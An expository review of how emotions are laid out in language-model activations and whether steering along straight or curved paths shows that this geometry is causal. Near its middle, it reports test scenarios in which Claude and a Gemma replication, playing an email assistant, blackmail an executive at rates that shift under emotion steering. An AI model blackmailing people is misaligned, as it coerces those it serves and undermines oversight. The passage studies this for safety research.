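# Causal tests of emotion geometry by steering language models

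## Emotion geometry and activation steering

Activation steering changes what a language model writes by altering its activations, the numbers it computes as it runs, without retraining it or changing the prompt. Emotion geometry is the study of how those activations differ when a model handles joyful, angry, sad or indifferent text. Researchers average the activations for each emotion, measure the distances between the averages, and draw the result as a map. Pleasant emotions gather on one side and unpleasant ones on the other, and several groups have found arrangements that psychologists had already proposed for human feeling. Because these maps come only from recorded activations, they don't show whether the geometry affects what the model does, and steering is the obvious way to test that.

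Suppose a map of emotions places joy and anger far apart, with neutral text between them. A researcher has a model write a sentence on each of several runs, pushing its activations a little further from the joy end towards the anger end each time. The first runs produce cheerful sentences and the last produce furious ones. The sentences in between might be emotionally flat, as the map suggests. They might also be agitated without being clearly pleasant or unpleasant, mix cheerful and furious words, or be gibberish. What each result would imply about the map depends on how the researcher made the map and how they pushed the activations.

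### Activations, centroids and directions

A language model reads and writes text in tokens, which are words or pieces of words. In a transformer, the design behind nearly all current language models, each token position has a vector (a long list of numbers) that passes through a stack of layers. Each layer takes the vector as input and adds its own contribution, so the vector accumulates the contributions of earlier layers. This vector is called the residual stream. In *Latent Structure of Affective Representations in Large Language Models*, Choi and Weber (2026) steered LLaMA-3-70B-Instruct, which has 80 layers and a vector of 8,192 numbers at each position. An activation at a given layer is therefore a point in a space of 8,192 dimensions.

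A text's emotion, topic, length and grammar all affect where that point falls. Averaging over many texts with the same emotion removes most of the effect of the other three. The mean activation over all examples of one emotion is that emotion's centroid. Subtracting the centroid of neutral text, or of another emotion, gives an emotion direction, a vector that points from the subtracted centroid towards the emotion's own.

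Studies differ in how they derive emotion directions from a model's activations. Sun, Yan and colleagues (2026), in *Valence-Arousal Subspace in LLMs*, took comments from GoEmotions, a public collection of Reddit comments with human emotion labels, recorded the activation at the last token of each, and subtracted the average for neutral comments. Hollowell (2026), in *The Geometry of Emotion Representations Across Scale, Depth, and Instruction Tuning*, used 205,200 short stories that Claude Sonnet 4.5 wrote to depict 171 emotions, averaged the residual stream from the fiftieth token onwards, and subtracted the average over all the stories. The zero point of Hollowell's map is therefore the average emotional story, and neutral text may not be at that point. Choi and Weber trained a classifier on each pair of emotions and used the direction perpendicular to its boundary for steering.

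### Valence, arousal and two layouts

Psychologists often describe emotions by their valence, which is how pleasant or unpleasant they are, and their arousal, which is how activated or calm they are. Joy and anger differ sharply in valence but much less in arousal.

Russell (1980), in *A Circumplex Model of Affect*, arranged affective concepts around a circle, called the circumplex, with valence and arousal as its axes. Pleasure is at 0 degrees, excitement at 45, arousal at 90, distress at 135 and displeasure at 180, with the calmer states around the lower half. The centre represents neutral valence and medium arousal, according to *Relationship Between Valence and Arousal for Subjective Experience in a Real-life Setting* (Nandy, Nandy and Walters, 2023).

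In the V-shaped layout, arousal is lowest at neutral valence and rises as emotions become more positive or more negative. *Facial EMG sensing for monitoring affect using a wearable device* gives a small example. Viewers rated short videos on nine-point scales, and mean arousal was 6.67 for unpleasant videos, 3.42 for neutral ones and 5.88 for pleasant ones.

Evidence for a V-shaped relation between valence and arousal in human feeling is mixed. *The Relation Between Valence and Arousal in Subjective Experience*, by Kuppens, Tuerlinckx and colleagues, identified six relations that a century of literature had proposed or assumed, judged the existing evidence inconclusive, and fitted the six to eight data sets. According to Nandy and colleagues, an asymmetric V fitted best at the group level in all but one data set but explained very little of the variance. The 2017 follow-up, *The Relation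 Between Valence and Arousal in Subjective Experience Varies With Personality*, kept the V as the general pattern but stressed large differences between individuals. *On the relationship between valence and arousal in samples across the globe* studied 8,590 people in 33 societies and found that arousal rose with positive valence but not with negative valence, which supported neither a symmetric V nor independence. Nandy and colleagues collected 18,357 daily reports from 155 residents of supportive housing in Texas and found a nearly linear relation, with arousal rising as valence rose.

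The two layouts don't necessarily conflict. *Toward a common theory for learning from reward, affect, and motivation* notes that affective states fill the whole circle of valence and arousal, while the pictures and words that experimenters use to provoke them often fall in a U or a boomerang. The layout a language model appears to have might therefore depend on the choice of texts. That can't be the whole explanation, because Sun and colleagues fitted a circle and Choi and Weber found a V, even though both started from GoEmotions. Their models and fitting methods differed.

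The circle and the V imply different paths between joy and anger, which are both fairly high in arousal. On the circle, the shorter path runs over the top, through excitement and then something like alarm, and never comes near neutral. On the V, the path runs down one arm to neutral and up the other. A straight line between the two emotions follows neither path. It crosses a region of middling valence and high arousal, which is empty on the V and lies inside the rim, above the centre, on the circle.

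All three routes begin pleasant and end unpleasant, so a test that scores only valence will show a neutral midpoint whichever route the model took. The routes differ in arousal at that midpoint, which is low on the V, high on the circle, and fairly high on the straight line.

### How a fit makes a map

Nobody can look at 8,192 dimensions, so every picture of emotion geometry depends on a method that reduces them to two or three.

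Principal component analysis (PCA) finds the direction along which the emotion vectors vary most, then the direction at right angles to it that accounts for most of the remaining variance, and so on. In the six models that Hollowell measured, all from Google's open Gemma 2 family, the first component accounts for 27 to 32 percent of the variance and correlates with human valence ratings at .71 to .78. The second accounts for 13 to 14 percent and correlates with arousal ratings more weakly and less consistently, at .36 to .67. Together they account for 40 to 45 percent, so a two-dimensional plot leaves out more than half of the variance among the emotion vectors in these models.

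Multidimensional scaling (MDS) needs no vectors, only a table of distances between items. In the classical version, let D be the table for n items, let D² be the same table with every entry squared, and let J = I − (1/n)11ᵀ, a matrix that subtracts averages. The method computes

B = −½ J D² J

and finds the eigenvectors of B with the largest eigenvalues. Each eigenvector, scaled by the square root of its eigenvalue, supplies one coordinate for every item, and the resulting points lie about as far apart as the table demands. The distances can come from anywhere. In Choi and Weber's main analysis they are classifier accuracies: two emotions count as far apart if a classifier trained on the activations can easily tell them apart.

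Isomap runs MDS on a different table of distances. It links each item only to its nearest neighbours and measures the distance between remote items as the length of the shortest chain of links. This length estimates geodesic distance, which is the distance along a curved surface rather than straight through the space around it. The two tips of a V can be close together in a straight line but far apart along the V itself. Isomap uses the longer distance, so it tends to open a V into a line with neutral in the middle.

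Wurgaft, Rager and colleagues (2026), in *Manifold Steering Reveals the Shared Geometry of Neural Network Representation and Behavior*, measured geodesic distance by drawing smooth curves through centroids and adding up short steps along them. A straight line is also a geodesic if we treat the space as flat. Oozeer, Raval and colleagues (2026), in *Riemannian-Manifold Steering*, use this as the basis of a general treatment where straight and curved steering both follow shortest paths and differ only in the rule for measuring length.

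To steer towards a point on a two-dimensional map, a researcher has to turn its two coordinates back into an activation of 8,192 numbers. With PCA, the researcher can do this by multiplying each coordinate by its component direction, adding the products together, and adding back the mean. The result is an activation, though it lacks whatever the discarded components held. MDS and Isomap give coordinates for the labels but no way to convert them back into activations. The point halfway between joy and anger on such a map corresponds to no particular activation, and if the only input is a table of classifier accuracies, there is nothing to compute one from. Someone who finds a V shape this way has to return to the original recorded activations to get something to steer with, and the result is usually a straight direction.

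Wurgaft and colleagues avoid the problem by fitting the curve in activation space from the start. They compress the activations to 64 dimensions with PCA and fit a spline (a smooth curve that passes through given points) through the centroids. The spline maps each position along the curve to a point in activation space. They studied weekdays, months, letters, ages, some artificial grids and a simulated car, but not emotions.

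### Adding a vector and replacing an activation

The usual intervention is additive steering. With h for the activation, v for a direction and α for a strength that the researcher sets, the model continues from

h + αv

in place of h. The addition normally happens at every token position and again for each new token the model writes. Choi and Weber do it at three layers, Sun and colleagues at every layer.

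Adding a steering vector shifts every activation by the same amount, so where an activation ends up depends on where it started. If one token's activation lies at −1 along the joy direction and another's lies at 2, adding 3 moves them to 2 and 5. If the joy centroid lies at 2, the first activation is now level with it, but the second is well past it and perhaps off-manifold, in a region the model rarely or never reaches without intervention. The addition also changes nothing orthogonal to the joy direction, so even the first activation matches the centroid along only one of thousands of dimensions.

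Activation replacement overwrites h with a chosen point h* and lets the model carry on from there. The starting point drops out, and every input sits at h* at that layer. A researcher can then move h* in small steps along a straight line or along a curve and record the output at each step; Wurgaft and colleagues used 50 steps per path. Only replacement answers the question of what the model does at this spot on the map. (Adding h* − h, worked out afresh for each token, would also do it, but that is replacement under another name.)

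Fully overwriting an activation with an emotion centroid also removes the information it holds about things other than emotion. A joy centroid averages over many texts on different subjects, so a model that continues from it has lost, at that position and layer, most of the information about its own sentence. This may do little harm when a question has a one-word answer, such as which day comes four days after Monday, but it could do a lot in a paragraph of free prose. This is one reason additive steering remains the common choice for emotions, even though it tests the emotion map less directly.

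### What a steering test can support

A successful steering test supports at least the claim that a direction affects the text. For example, readers or an automatic scorer might find the text more pleasant when a researcher adds the joy vector, but not when the researcher adds a random vector of the same length. A descriptive fit cannot establish this. Sun and colleagues say that finding a circle does not show that it influences behaviour, and they ran their interventions for that reason. Hollowell's earlier paper on a single Gemma model, *Replicating the Geometry of Emotion Representations in a Base Open-Weights Model* (2026), excludes causal analysis from its scope.

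A stronger claim is that the map's distances or angles predict the effects of steering. If joy lies near pride and far from disgust, a push towards joy should raise pride more than disgust. Success with single vectors does not establish this, because shuffling the labels on the map would leave every vector working exactly as well as before but make the predictions about neighbours wrong. *Do Emotion Concepts Generalize Across Sources, Modalities, and Architectures in Vision-Language Models?* (2026) similarly argues that transferring single vectors between models does not by itself show that a group of related concepts has kept its geometry and causal function.

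The claim that the curve itself matters is the hardest to support. It requires two sets of runs that share their start and end points and differ only in the route, and the text produced along the way must differ as the curve's shape predicts. Results at the endpoints cannot test this claim, because the straight and curved paths are identical there.

There are three views on how much the evidence shows. The first is that straight directions are enough, because adding them reliably shifts the emotional tone of the text and the curvature is too slight to matter. The second is that steering should follow the fitted curve, because a straight line between two emotions can pass through activations that the model does not produce without steering, which makes the output worse. The third, more sceptical view is that successful steering does not test the shape, since a vector can work whatever shape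 is fitted to the centroids.

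## The case for straight emotion directions

If straight directions are enough, adding a fixed vector to the residual stream at increasing strength should steadily change the pleasantness or intensity of the text in the predicted direction. Sun and colleagues tested this in three models (Llama 3.1-8B-Instruct, Qwen3-8B and Qwen3-14B). They found one axis for valence and one for arousal in each model, pushed activations along those axes in straight lines, and scored the affect of the generated text.

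### Building the two axes

GoEmotions has 211,225 labelled samples, with 27 emotion labels and a neutral class. Sun and colleagues kept only the comments with exactly one emotion label. They then subtracted the neutral centroid from each emotion's centroid to get 27 emotion directions at every layer.

They then asked each model to rate the 27 emotion words for valence and arousal on scales from −1 to +1, and averaged the answers over three wordings of the prompt. Llama rated joy at 0.90 for valence and 0.87 for arousal, anger at −0.67 and 0.87, and sadness at −0.80 and −0.60. Only sadness and disappointment got negative arousal ratings, and the average arousal over the 27 words was about 0.51, so the calm half of the scale is nearly empty. This may matter for the steering results below.

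The next step connects the ratings to the vectors. PCA on the 27 vectors, after subtraction of their mean, gives each emotion a short list of coordinates. Let Z be the table of those coordinates, with one row per emotion, and let y_V be the valence ratings with their own mean subtracted. Ridge regression finds the weights β that best turn coordinates into ratings:

β_V = argmin over β of ‖Zβ − y_V‖² + λ‖β‖²

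The first term penalises errors in the predicted ratings. The second penalises large weights, and λ sets how heavily. The weight penalty is there because, with only 27 ratings, an unpenalised regression on all 26 possible components would fit any 27 numbers exactly, including random ones.

The weights then become a direction in activation space,

w_V = Uβ_V

where the columns of U are the component directions, and the result is scaled to length 1. The arousal axis w_A comes from the arousal ratings in the same way. Finally, Gram–Schmidt orthogonalisation puts the two axes at right angles by taking out of one whatever it shares with the other. If the valence axis stays as it is, for instance, the arousal axis becomes

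w_A − (w_A · w_V)w_V

scaled back to length 1. After this step, adding a multiple of w_V to an activation changes its valence coordinate at that layer and leaves its arousal coordinate alone.

Valence was much easier to find than arousal. In Llama, the first principal component correlated with the valence ratings at 0.89 in the best layer, while no single component did better than 0.54 for arousal. Combining several components raised the correlations to 0.97 for valence and 0.87 for arousal. In the two Qwen models, the correlations were 0.96 and 0.97 for valence, and 0.79 and 0.81 for arousal.

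These figures come from the emotions used to fit the regression, so testing the axes on other words is a better check. Sun and colleagues took 44,728 English words that people had rated for valence and arousal, ran each through the model, and measured its position on the two axes. Position on the valence axis correlated with the human ratings at 0.71 in the best layer. For arousal the best correlation was 0.23, which is reliably above zero with so many words but too low to predict much about any one of them. They attribute this to arousal depending on context, which a single word lacks. That's plausible, and it would mean that the arousal axis works better on whole sentences than 0.23 suggests.

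They also refitted the axes using human ratings of the emotion words instead of the models' own. The arousal correlation improved in all three models, to 0.95 in Llama, and valence stayed at 0.97. The new valence axes pointed almost the same way as the old ones, with a cosine similarity above 0.90 at every layer (1 means the same direction and 0 a right angle). The arousal axes matched less closely, with a similarity above 0.65, so the arousal axis depends noticeably on whose ratings are used to fit it.

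### The fitted circle

Projecting the 27 vectors onto the two axes places each emotion in a plane. In Llama, joy and gratitude lie opposite sadness and grief along one axis, and excitement and anger are separated from relief and sadness along the other. Sun and colleagues fitted a circle to the points by least squares and calculated a circularity score. The score is the points' mean distance from the fitted centre divided by the standard deviation of those distances, so it would be infinite for a perfect circle, where every point is equally far from the centre.

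| Model | Circularity (layer) | Radius |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1-8B | 4.08 (layer 5) | 0.37 |
| Qwen3-8B | 3.13 (layer 6) | 0.37 |
| Qwen3-14B | 2.76 (layer 24) | 0.39 |

A score of 4.08 means that the distances vary by about a quarter of their average, and a score of 2.76 by a little over a third. The case for straight directions doesn't depend on whether scores of this size indicate a ring. Someone who favors straight directions can regard the circle as a picture of where 27 emotions happen to fall on two straight axes, and steer with the axes alone.

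### Steering along the axes

Because the axes are at right angles and have length 1, a push at angle θ in the plane amounts to replacing an activation h with

h + α(cos θ · w_V + sin θ · w_A)

The steering vector pushes towards pleasant at 0 degrees, aroused at 90, unpleasant at 180 and calm at 270. Sun and colleagues tried 12 angles, 30 degrees apart, at 45 strengths from 0.01 to 0.45. They added the vector at every layer and token position, and always took the model's most probable next token so no difference between runs came from random sampling.

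The 130 prompts avoided emotional language. Sixty asked for a neutral scene, such as someone opening a letter, and 40 asked the model to continue a story. Another 20 asked it to reflect on experiences like waiting for news. The other ten were factual questions, such as what photosynthesis is.

Two automatic scorers rated the output. VADER uses a dictionary to add up the sentiment of the words in a text and returns a number from −1 to +1. VAD-BERT, a small language model trained on sentences with human ratings, estimates valence and arousal separately on a scale from 1 to 5. Without steering, the text averaged 3.05 for valence and 3.29 for arousal, so both scores had room to rise or fall. Steering at full strength changed the VAD-BERT scores as follows.

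| Direction of the push | Change in valence | Change in arousal |
|---|---|---|
| Pleasant (0°) | +0.75 | +0.49 |
| Aroused (90°) | negligible | +0.50 |
| Unpleasant (180°) | −0.73 | +0.22 |
| Calm (270°) | negligible | −0.16 |

The valence column supports the straight-direction view about as well as it could. Opposite pushes along the valence axis had opposite effects of nearly equal size, and pushes along the arousal axis barely changed valence. VADER sentiment scores, which are computed quite differently, showed a similar pattern. The regression used only the model's ratings of 27 words, yet the resulting axis controls the tone of stories about letters and airports.

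Steering worked less well for arousal. Steering towards calm shifted the text about a third as far as steering towards high arousal, even though the unsteered text was more than two points above the bottom of the scale. One possible reason is that the regression was fitted on so few calm emotions. It may also be hard to make a neutral description of someone closing a notebook any calmer.

The strength of the pushes is a more serious concern. On a different set of prompts, which tested when Llama refuses requests, Sun and colleagues counted how often steering produced out-of-distribution text, meaning output unlike what the model normally writes. The share stayed below 2 percent up to a strength of 0.20. At 0.45, it was 29 to 71 percent for pushes along the arousal axis and 84 to 94 percent for pushes towards unpleasant. The −0.73 in the table also comes from a strength of 0.45. The neutral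 prompts may have held up better, but the scorer gives broken text a score too, and no human readers checked the output. Sun and colleagues acknowledge that human evaluation would be stronger evidence.

Affect did change steadily as steering strength increased, so the effect doesn't appear only at the extreme. Llama also kept its other abilities under moderate steering along the arousal axis. Its accuracy on a set of mathematics problems stayed within a percentage point of its usual 39.2 percent at strengths up to 0.10, and its score for following instructions stayed within two points at strengths up to 0.20. Straight steering of valence seems to work at moderate strengths, with smaller effects than the table shows.

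There is less evidence across models for steering than for the axes. The affect test used steering strengths that suited Llama, and Sun and colleagues reproduced only the effect of arousal steering on refusals in the Qwen models. Both Qwen models needed strengths about seven times larger for comparable changes.

### How a straight push traced a V

Steering towards pleasant raised the text's arousal by 0.49, almost exactly as much as steering along the arousal axis itself, and steering towards unpleasant raised it by 0.22. As the steering strength goes from full unpleasant through zero to full pleasant, the plot of the text's arousal against its valence forms a V with its low point at neutral and a pleasant arm about twice as steep as the unpleasant one, even though steering only added multiples of one fixed vector to the activations.

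An imperfect valence axis can't explain this by itself. If the axis had some arousal mixed in, either because the fit was poor or because the axes of neighbouring layers don't line up, adding the vector would raise arousal and subtracting it would lower arousal by the same amount. The average of the two signed changes, 0.355, is the part that doesn't depend on the direction of the push, and half the difference between them, 0.135, is the part that reverses with it. The mixing could explain the 0.135 but not the larger 0.355.

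A simple example shows how a straight path in activation space can produce a bent path in the ratings. Imagine that the residual stream stores valence as a single number v, that neutral text has v = 0, and that readers' arousal ratings follow

A = a₀ + c|v|

with c positive, because people find strongly worded text more arousing whether it is pleasant or not. Adding αw_V moves v to α and raises A by cα. Subtracting it moves v to −α and raises A by cα again. The activations have moved along a line and the ratings along a V, and the whole bend comes from the formula that turns one into the other.

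The same holds for any smooth relation between activations and scores. If f(h) is the arousal score of the text that results from activation h, then for small steps t along a direction w

f(h + tw) ≈ f(h) + t(∇f · w) + ½t²(wᵀMw)

where ∇f is the gradient of f, and M is the matrix of its second derivatives. The middle term changes sign when the push reverses. The last term contains t², so it has the same sign whichever way the push goes, and it vanishes only if f happens to be straight along w. Between the activation and the score lie the remaining layers of the model, the choice of each word, and a scorer trained on human judgements. There is no reason to expect all of that to be linear.

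Sun and colleagues attribute the bend to language. Published ratings of English words show that people tend to find very pleasant and very unpleasant content more arousing than neutral content, so a push towards stronger valence in either direction "naturally induces more arousing text". This explanation fits the V-shaped pattern that some psychologists have found in human ratings, and it doesn't require curvature in the model. Alternatively, strong pushes of any kind might make text look agitated to the scorer because the text is starting to break down. The push towards calm did lower arousal, which is evidence against a large effect of this kind. But the drop was slight, as it would be if a general rise cancelled part of the intended fall. Scoring the text after pushes in random directions would separate the two explanations. Sun and colleagues did steer in nine random directions as controls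 for their tests of refusal and of agreement with users' opinions, where the random pushes had little effect.

The V in the text helps the case for straight directions. Steering with one vector and varying only its strength can apparently produce text that runs from unpleasant through neutral to pleasant, with arousal falling and then rising. Choi and Weber's V in recorded activations may therefore not require steering down one arm and up the other.

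This holds only for a line through neutral. The prompts were neutral and the midpoint of the slide was the unsteered model, so the text there had to be neutral. The straight line from the joy centroid to the anger centroid may never come near neutral. Steering along it might produce text that follows the V or text that stays agitated throughout, and the results for the valence axis don't show which.

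Straight steering can produce the V in the text, but the V doesn't show that the activations are flat either. A curved arrangement of activations would produce the same V if the scorer responded to them linearly.

### Emotion vectors in Claude Sonnet 4.5

In *Emotion Concepts and their Function in a Large Language Model*, Sofroniew, Kauvar and colleagues (2026) at Anthropic used a separate vector for each emotion instead of the two general axes used by Sun and colleagues. For each of 171 emotion words, they had Anthropic's model Claude Sonnet 4.5 write short stories about characters with that emotion, 12 on each of 100 topics. They told the model not to use the emotion word or its direct synonyms, so the stories had to convey anger, for example, through a cracked coffee cup or a slammed door.

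They turned the stories into vectors by the same averaging and subtraction that Hollowell used, then removed patterns unrelated to emotion. To do this, they recorded activations on dialogues with no emotional content, found the principal components that explained half of the variance in those activations, and deleted those components from the emotion vectors. Most of their results use a layer about two-thirds of the way through the model.

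The first two principal components of the vectors roughly match the familiar dimensions of valence and arousal. The first accounts for 26 percent of the variance and runs from fear and panic to joy and optimism. The second accounts for 15 percent and separates serene, reflective emotions from angry or playful ones. For the 45 emotions that also appear in a study of human ratings, the first component correlates with valence at 0.81 and the second with arousal at 0.66. Sofroniew and colleagues weren't surprised by this and expected a much simpler model of word meanings to show something similar. As in Sun and colleagues' models, valence is clearer than arousal, which is spread over the second and third components depending on the layer.

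In their simplest steering test, they asked the model how an unspecified man feels and began its answer with "He feels". They added an emotion vector at those tokens with a strength of 0.5, meaning half the typical activation length at that layer. Each vector raised the probability of its own emotion word and lowered the probabilities of the others. Without steering, the model described the man as frustrated and defeated, with slumped posture. With the calm vector, it described him leaning back with his hands behind his head, and with the sad vector, sitting on the floor of an empty room.

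The effect was weaker when the question was about the model's own feelings. Steering again raised the probability of the matching word, along with related words, but it changed the continuations less. With the angry vector, for example, the model wrote that its systems were running and that it was ready to help. A vector's effect on tone therefore depends partly on what the model is writing about.

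In another test, they asked the model to describe an activity and steered it at varying strengths on the words that named the activity. With the blissful vector at a strength of 0.1, the model described explaining science in simple terms as wonderful. With the hostile vector at 0.3, it wrote that people who attempt this expose their own ignorance. By 0.5, the hostile text was a stream of insults unrelated to the activity. The tone intensified as the steering strength increased, as a straight direction predicts, but the text stopped describing the activity before the strength reached the top of the range. These are individual examples, not scored measurements, so they show that the tone can intensify with strength but not how steadily.

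### Steering preferences

The test of preferences produced more quantitative evidence. Sofroniew and colleagues listed 64 activities, from explaining scientific concepts to helping someone defraud elderly people, and had the model choose between pairs of them. They converted the choices into Elo scores, which are used in chess to rank players from their game results. They also measured how strongly the emotion vectors were active while the model read each activity's description. The blissful vector's activation correlated with the Elo scores at 0.71, and the hostile vector's at −0.74.

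The researchers then split the activities into two halves and steered only on the descriptions in one half. The blissful vector raised the Elo scores of those activities by 212 on average, and the hostile vector lowered them by 303. Across 35 emotion vectors, the size of the steering effect correlated at 0.85 with the correlation they had measured before any steering. Anthropic's *Emotion concepts and their function in a large language model* (2026), the company's own summary of the work, concludes that positive-valence emotions drive the model's preference for an option.

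The figure of 0.85 is stronger evidence than 35 separate successes would be. Suppose the model's preference for an activity depends on the activation h through a straight readout, u · h, for some fixed vector u. Adding αv then changes the preference by α(u · v). A vector v that points largely along u will also tend to be active when preference is high. Observed correlations and steering effects should then rank the emotions in roughly the same order, and they did. But all 35 effects were measured at a single steering strength, so the result supports the claim that direction determines the effect but doesn't test whether the effect is proportional to strength.

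Emotion vectors correlated with preferences about equally in all layers, but steering with the blissful and hostile vectors had a strong effect only in the middle layers. A direction's correlation with preference in recorded activations therefore doesn't show that steering along it will have a strong effect.

### Anger and proportional control

Sofroniew and colleagues also found that emotion vectors changed how often the model misbehaved in test scenarios. In one, the model plays an email assistant that could blackmail an executive with a secret. The angry vector made blackmail more frequent up to a strength of about 0.025 and less frequent beyond that. At 0.1, the model was so furious in its writing that it told the whole company the secret, which, as Anthropic points out, destroyed its leverage.

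The fall in the blackmail rate counts against the expectation that more of a vector produces more of its effect. It counts less against the claim that straight directions control affect, because the rate measures only one act. The text seems to have become angrier with each increase in strength, and anger led to a different act once it was strong enough. Subtracting the calm vector at a strength of 0.1 often had the same result. However, nobody scored the anger of the text at each strength, so the steady rise in affect is inferred from a few transcripts. Extrapolating the blackmail rate from low strengths would have given a wrong prediction by a strength of 0.1.

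### Replications on open models

Outside researchers can't access Claude's internal activations, so independent checks of the method have to use other models. *Gemotions*, a self-published project, repeated it on a compressed version of Google's Gemma4-31B with 171,000 stories. The first principal component was valence at all 11 layers the project covers, and it explained 32 to 39 percent of the variance. The second separated stubborn and vindictive emotions from serene and nostalgic ones, which, according to the project's documentation, doesn't correspond cleanly to arousal. This result may differ less from Claude's than it seems, since Claude's second component also has serenity at one end and anger near the other. The valence direction still recurs across models more dependably than the arousal direction.

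The project's steering test used the blackmail scenario, with 100 trials per condition. The model blackmailed in 86 percent of trials without steering, 89 percent with the desperate vector added, 91 percent with the calm vector subtracted, and 82 percent with the calm vector added. All three changes are in the expected direction, but with 100 trials, chance alone typically moves such a rate by three or four points.

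In *Reproduction Report (Part 1)*, Hong (2026) applied the method, with all 171 emotions and 205,200 stories, to Llama 3.1 8B Instruct, the model Sun and colleagues used for most of their steering. Much of the original result replicated. In 9 of 12 short situations that imply an emotion without naming it, the matching vector was the most active. Of the 171 vectors, 139 had a correlation with the model's preferences above 0.3 or below −0.3.

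Steering with the vectors that went with liking an activity, however, made the model like the steered activities slightly less. Only 3 of the 35 vectors produced a change with the expected sign, and the correlation between the earlier measurement and the steering effect was −0.962, compared with +0.85 for Claude. The changes were tiny, at −4.6 Elo points for the "content" vector and +0.7 for the "hostile" one.

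Hong attributes the reversal to Llama's safety training. In this explanation, a pleasant vector makes helpful activities slightly more attractive and harmful ones much less attractive, so the average change is negative. An earlier run with 30 emotions and no harmful activities supports this explanation, because all ten vectors tested had the expected sign. The small size of the changes is harder to explain. Hong points to Llama's narrower range of preference scores, but that range is only two to four times narrower than Claude's, while the shift from a pleasant vector is nearly fifty times smaller.

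The choice of layer may partly explain the reversal. Hong steered at layer 21 of 32, about two-thirds of the way through, because Sofroniew and colleagues did most of their analysis at that depth. For preferences, though, they had steered across a range of middle layers and found little effect outside that range. A single push at layer 21 may come too late to affect how Llama chooses between two options. Hong lists the choice of layer among the details that the original paper left open, so the reversal is weak evidence against straight directions. It also concerns the model's choices, not the tone of its text. In the same model, Sun and colleagues' straight push along the valence axis did change the tone as predicted.

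## The case for curved paths between emotions

If a model's activations for emotional text lie along a curve, the straight line from joy to anger leaves that curve. The model's later layers rarely received activations like those on the line during training, so steering along it might produce confused or garbled text halfway.

The case for steering along a curve depends on whether emotions lie on one and whether following it works better than cutting across it. Choi and Weber found signs of a slight curve among emotions. The best evidence for following curves comes from Wurgaft and colleagues, who steered along weekdays, months, letters and ages.

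### A V in three models

Choi and Weber showed each model comments from GoEmotions and asked it to pick one emotion from a shuffled list. Gemma-2-9B matched the human label for 19.4 percent of comments, Mistral-7B for 13.7 percent and LLaMA-3-70B-Instruct for 21.3 percent. For the map, they used only the activations from correct answers, averaged over all tokens. They also dropped any emotion with fewer than 100 correct answers, which left 20 emotions for Gemma and 16 for Mistral. The map therefore describes models correctly labelling other people's comments. A model writing an angry sentence of its own may have different activations.

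The distance between two emotions was a classifier's accuracy on the 20 percent of activations held out from its training. An accuracy of 1 means the classifier separates the two emotions perfectly, and 0.5 is no better than guessing.

In all three models, neutral lies near the vertex of a V, with positive emotions such as joy, love and gratitude on one arm and negative ones such as sadness, anger and disgust on the other. The V appears in nearly every layer of Gemma. In Mistral, it is missing only from the early layers, where the classifiers can barely distinguish emotions.

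Choi and Weber rotated and scaled each map to fit people's valence and arousal ratings of the emotion words, then repeated the fit 2,000 times with shuffled labels. The true labels fitted significantly better in 36 of Gemma's 42 layers, 17 of Mistral's 32 and 34 of LLaMA's 80. This is good evidence that the layout follows human ratings, but weaker evidence that it forms a V, because a map that matched only the valence ratings might also fit the true labels better than shuffled ones.

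The layout doesn't depend entirely on classifiers. Using the angles between emotion centroids as distances gave similar clusters and a similar match with human ratings. This matters for steering because centroids are points in activation space that a researcher can steer towards. Choi and Weber also found a V when they applied much the same procedure to brain recordings of 123 people watching emotional videos. That could indicate a structure common to people and models, or just be a product of the procedure.

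### How far the curve bends

A V-shaped picture doesn't say how much a straight path would lose. Choi and Weber looked for curvature by comparing Isomap, which measures distance through chains of neighbours, with ordinary multidimensional scaling. They scored each map by its trustworthiness, which falls when the map makes emotions look like neighbours that aren't neighbours in the original data. For n emotions and neighbourhoods of size k, the score is

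T(k) = 1 − [2 / (nk(2n − 3k − 1))] Σᵢ Σⱼ (rᵢ(j) − k)

where j runs over the false neighbours of emotion i, and rᵢ(j) is j's true rank among i's neighbours (1 for the nearest). A map with no false neighbours scores 1.

Isomap did clearly better only when the map had one dimension, where its median gain in trustworthiness was 0.161 in Gemma and 0.127 in Mistral. With two or more dimensions, the two methods were generally within 0.03 of each other. Choi and Weber suggest that the one-dimensional gain comes from Isomap unrolling the V.

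That explanation works best for a narrow V. Flattening a narrow V onto its longest axis puts joy and anger in the same place, and unrolling it would separate them again. Flattening a wide V keeps the emotions in order from unpleasant to pleasant, so Isomap has little to correct. Choi and Weber found a prominent axis in many of Gemma's layers and interpreted it as valence, which suggests a wide V, so some of the gain may have another cause. They also chose Isomap's number of neighbours to maximise trustworthiness, and multidimensional scaling has no equivalent setting to tune.

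Their other measure was the ratio of geodesic distance, the length of the path along the surface, to straight-line distance. A ratio of 1 means the two are equal. For comparison, the ratio between the tips of a right-angled V is about 1.41. From the tenth to the ninetieth percentile, the ratios ran from 1.00 to 1.80 in Gemma and from 0.80 to 1.42 in Mistral.

No path is shorter than a straight line, so ratios below 1 show that the method is approximate. Choi and Weber call their measure "distance-like". The high ratios are also uncertain. Gemma's average classifier accuracy is above 0.9 at every layer, so most pairs of emotions are almost as far apart as the scale allows. A path with two links of 0.9 is 1.8 long, but no direct distance can exceed 1. If Isomap's links were accuracies like these, some of the high ratios come from adding up links and would appear even if the path weren't curved.

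The V is also a small part of the whole arrangement. Choi and Weber estimated that the variation among 20 emotions in Gemma is spread across about 17 dimensions, out of a possible 19. They conclude that the emotion spaces are "almost Euclidean", with a modest bend that doesn't stop straight-line methods from working. This favours straight directions over curved ones, although *Curveball Steering* (2026) reports ratios well above 1 in many regions of activation space for other concepts.

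Even a slight curve could matter between emotions that are far apart. Choi and Weber argue that the straight line from joy to anger may pass through the inside of the V, where there are few activations, and they tested this idea with a small steering experiment. They also found that when a model mislabelled a comment, the activation tended to lie between the correct emotion and the one the model chose, close to the classifier's boundary. This complicates their argument, because it shows that ordinary comments do produce activations between emotions. However, the boundary between joy and anger extends through thousands of dimensions, so an activation can be close to it and still be far from the straight line joining the two centroids.

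### Steering along a fitted curve

Wurgaft and colleagues tested curved paths on questions with short answers, such as which day comes four days after Monday, or how old Bob is if he is three years older than Alice. They recorded the residual stream of Llama 3.1 8B at the last token of each question, in layer 28 of 32. The centroid for Wednesday was the average of these activations over all questions whose correct answer is Wednesday.

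Their curve through the centroids is a function s that turns a position u into a point s(u) in activation space. For weekdays and months, the curve closes into a loop and u is an angle around it. For letters and ages it stays open, and u is the place in the sequence. If h₀ and h₁ are the activations at the two ends of a path, and u₀ and u₁ are their positions on the curve, the two ways of steering are

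straight: π(t) = (1 − t)h₀ + t h₁

curved: π(t) = s((1 − t)u₀ + t u₁)

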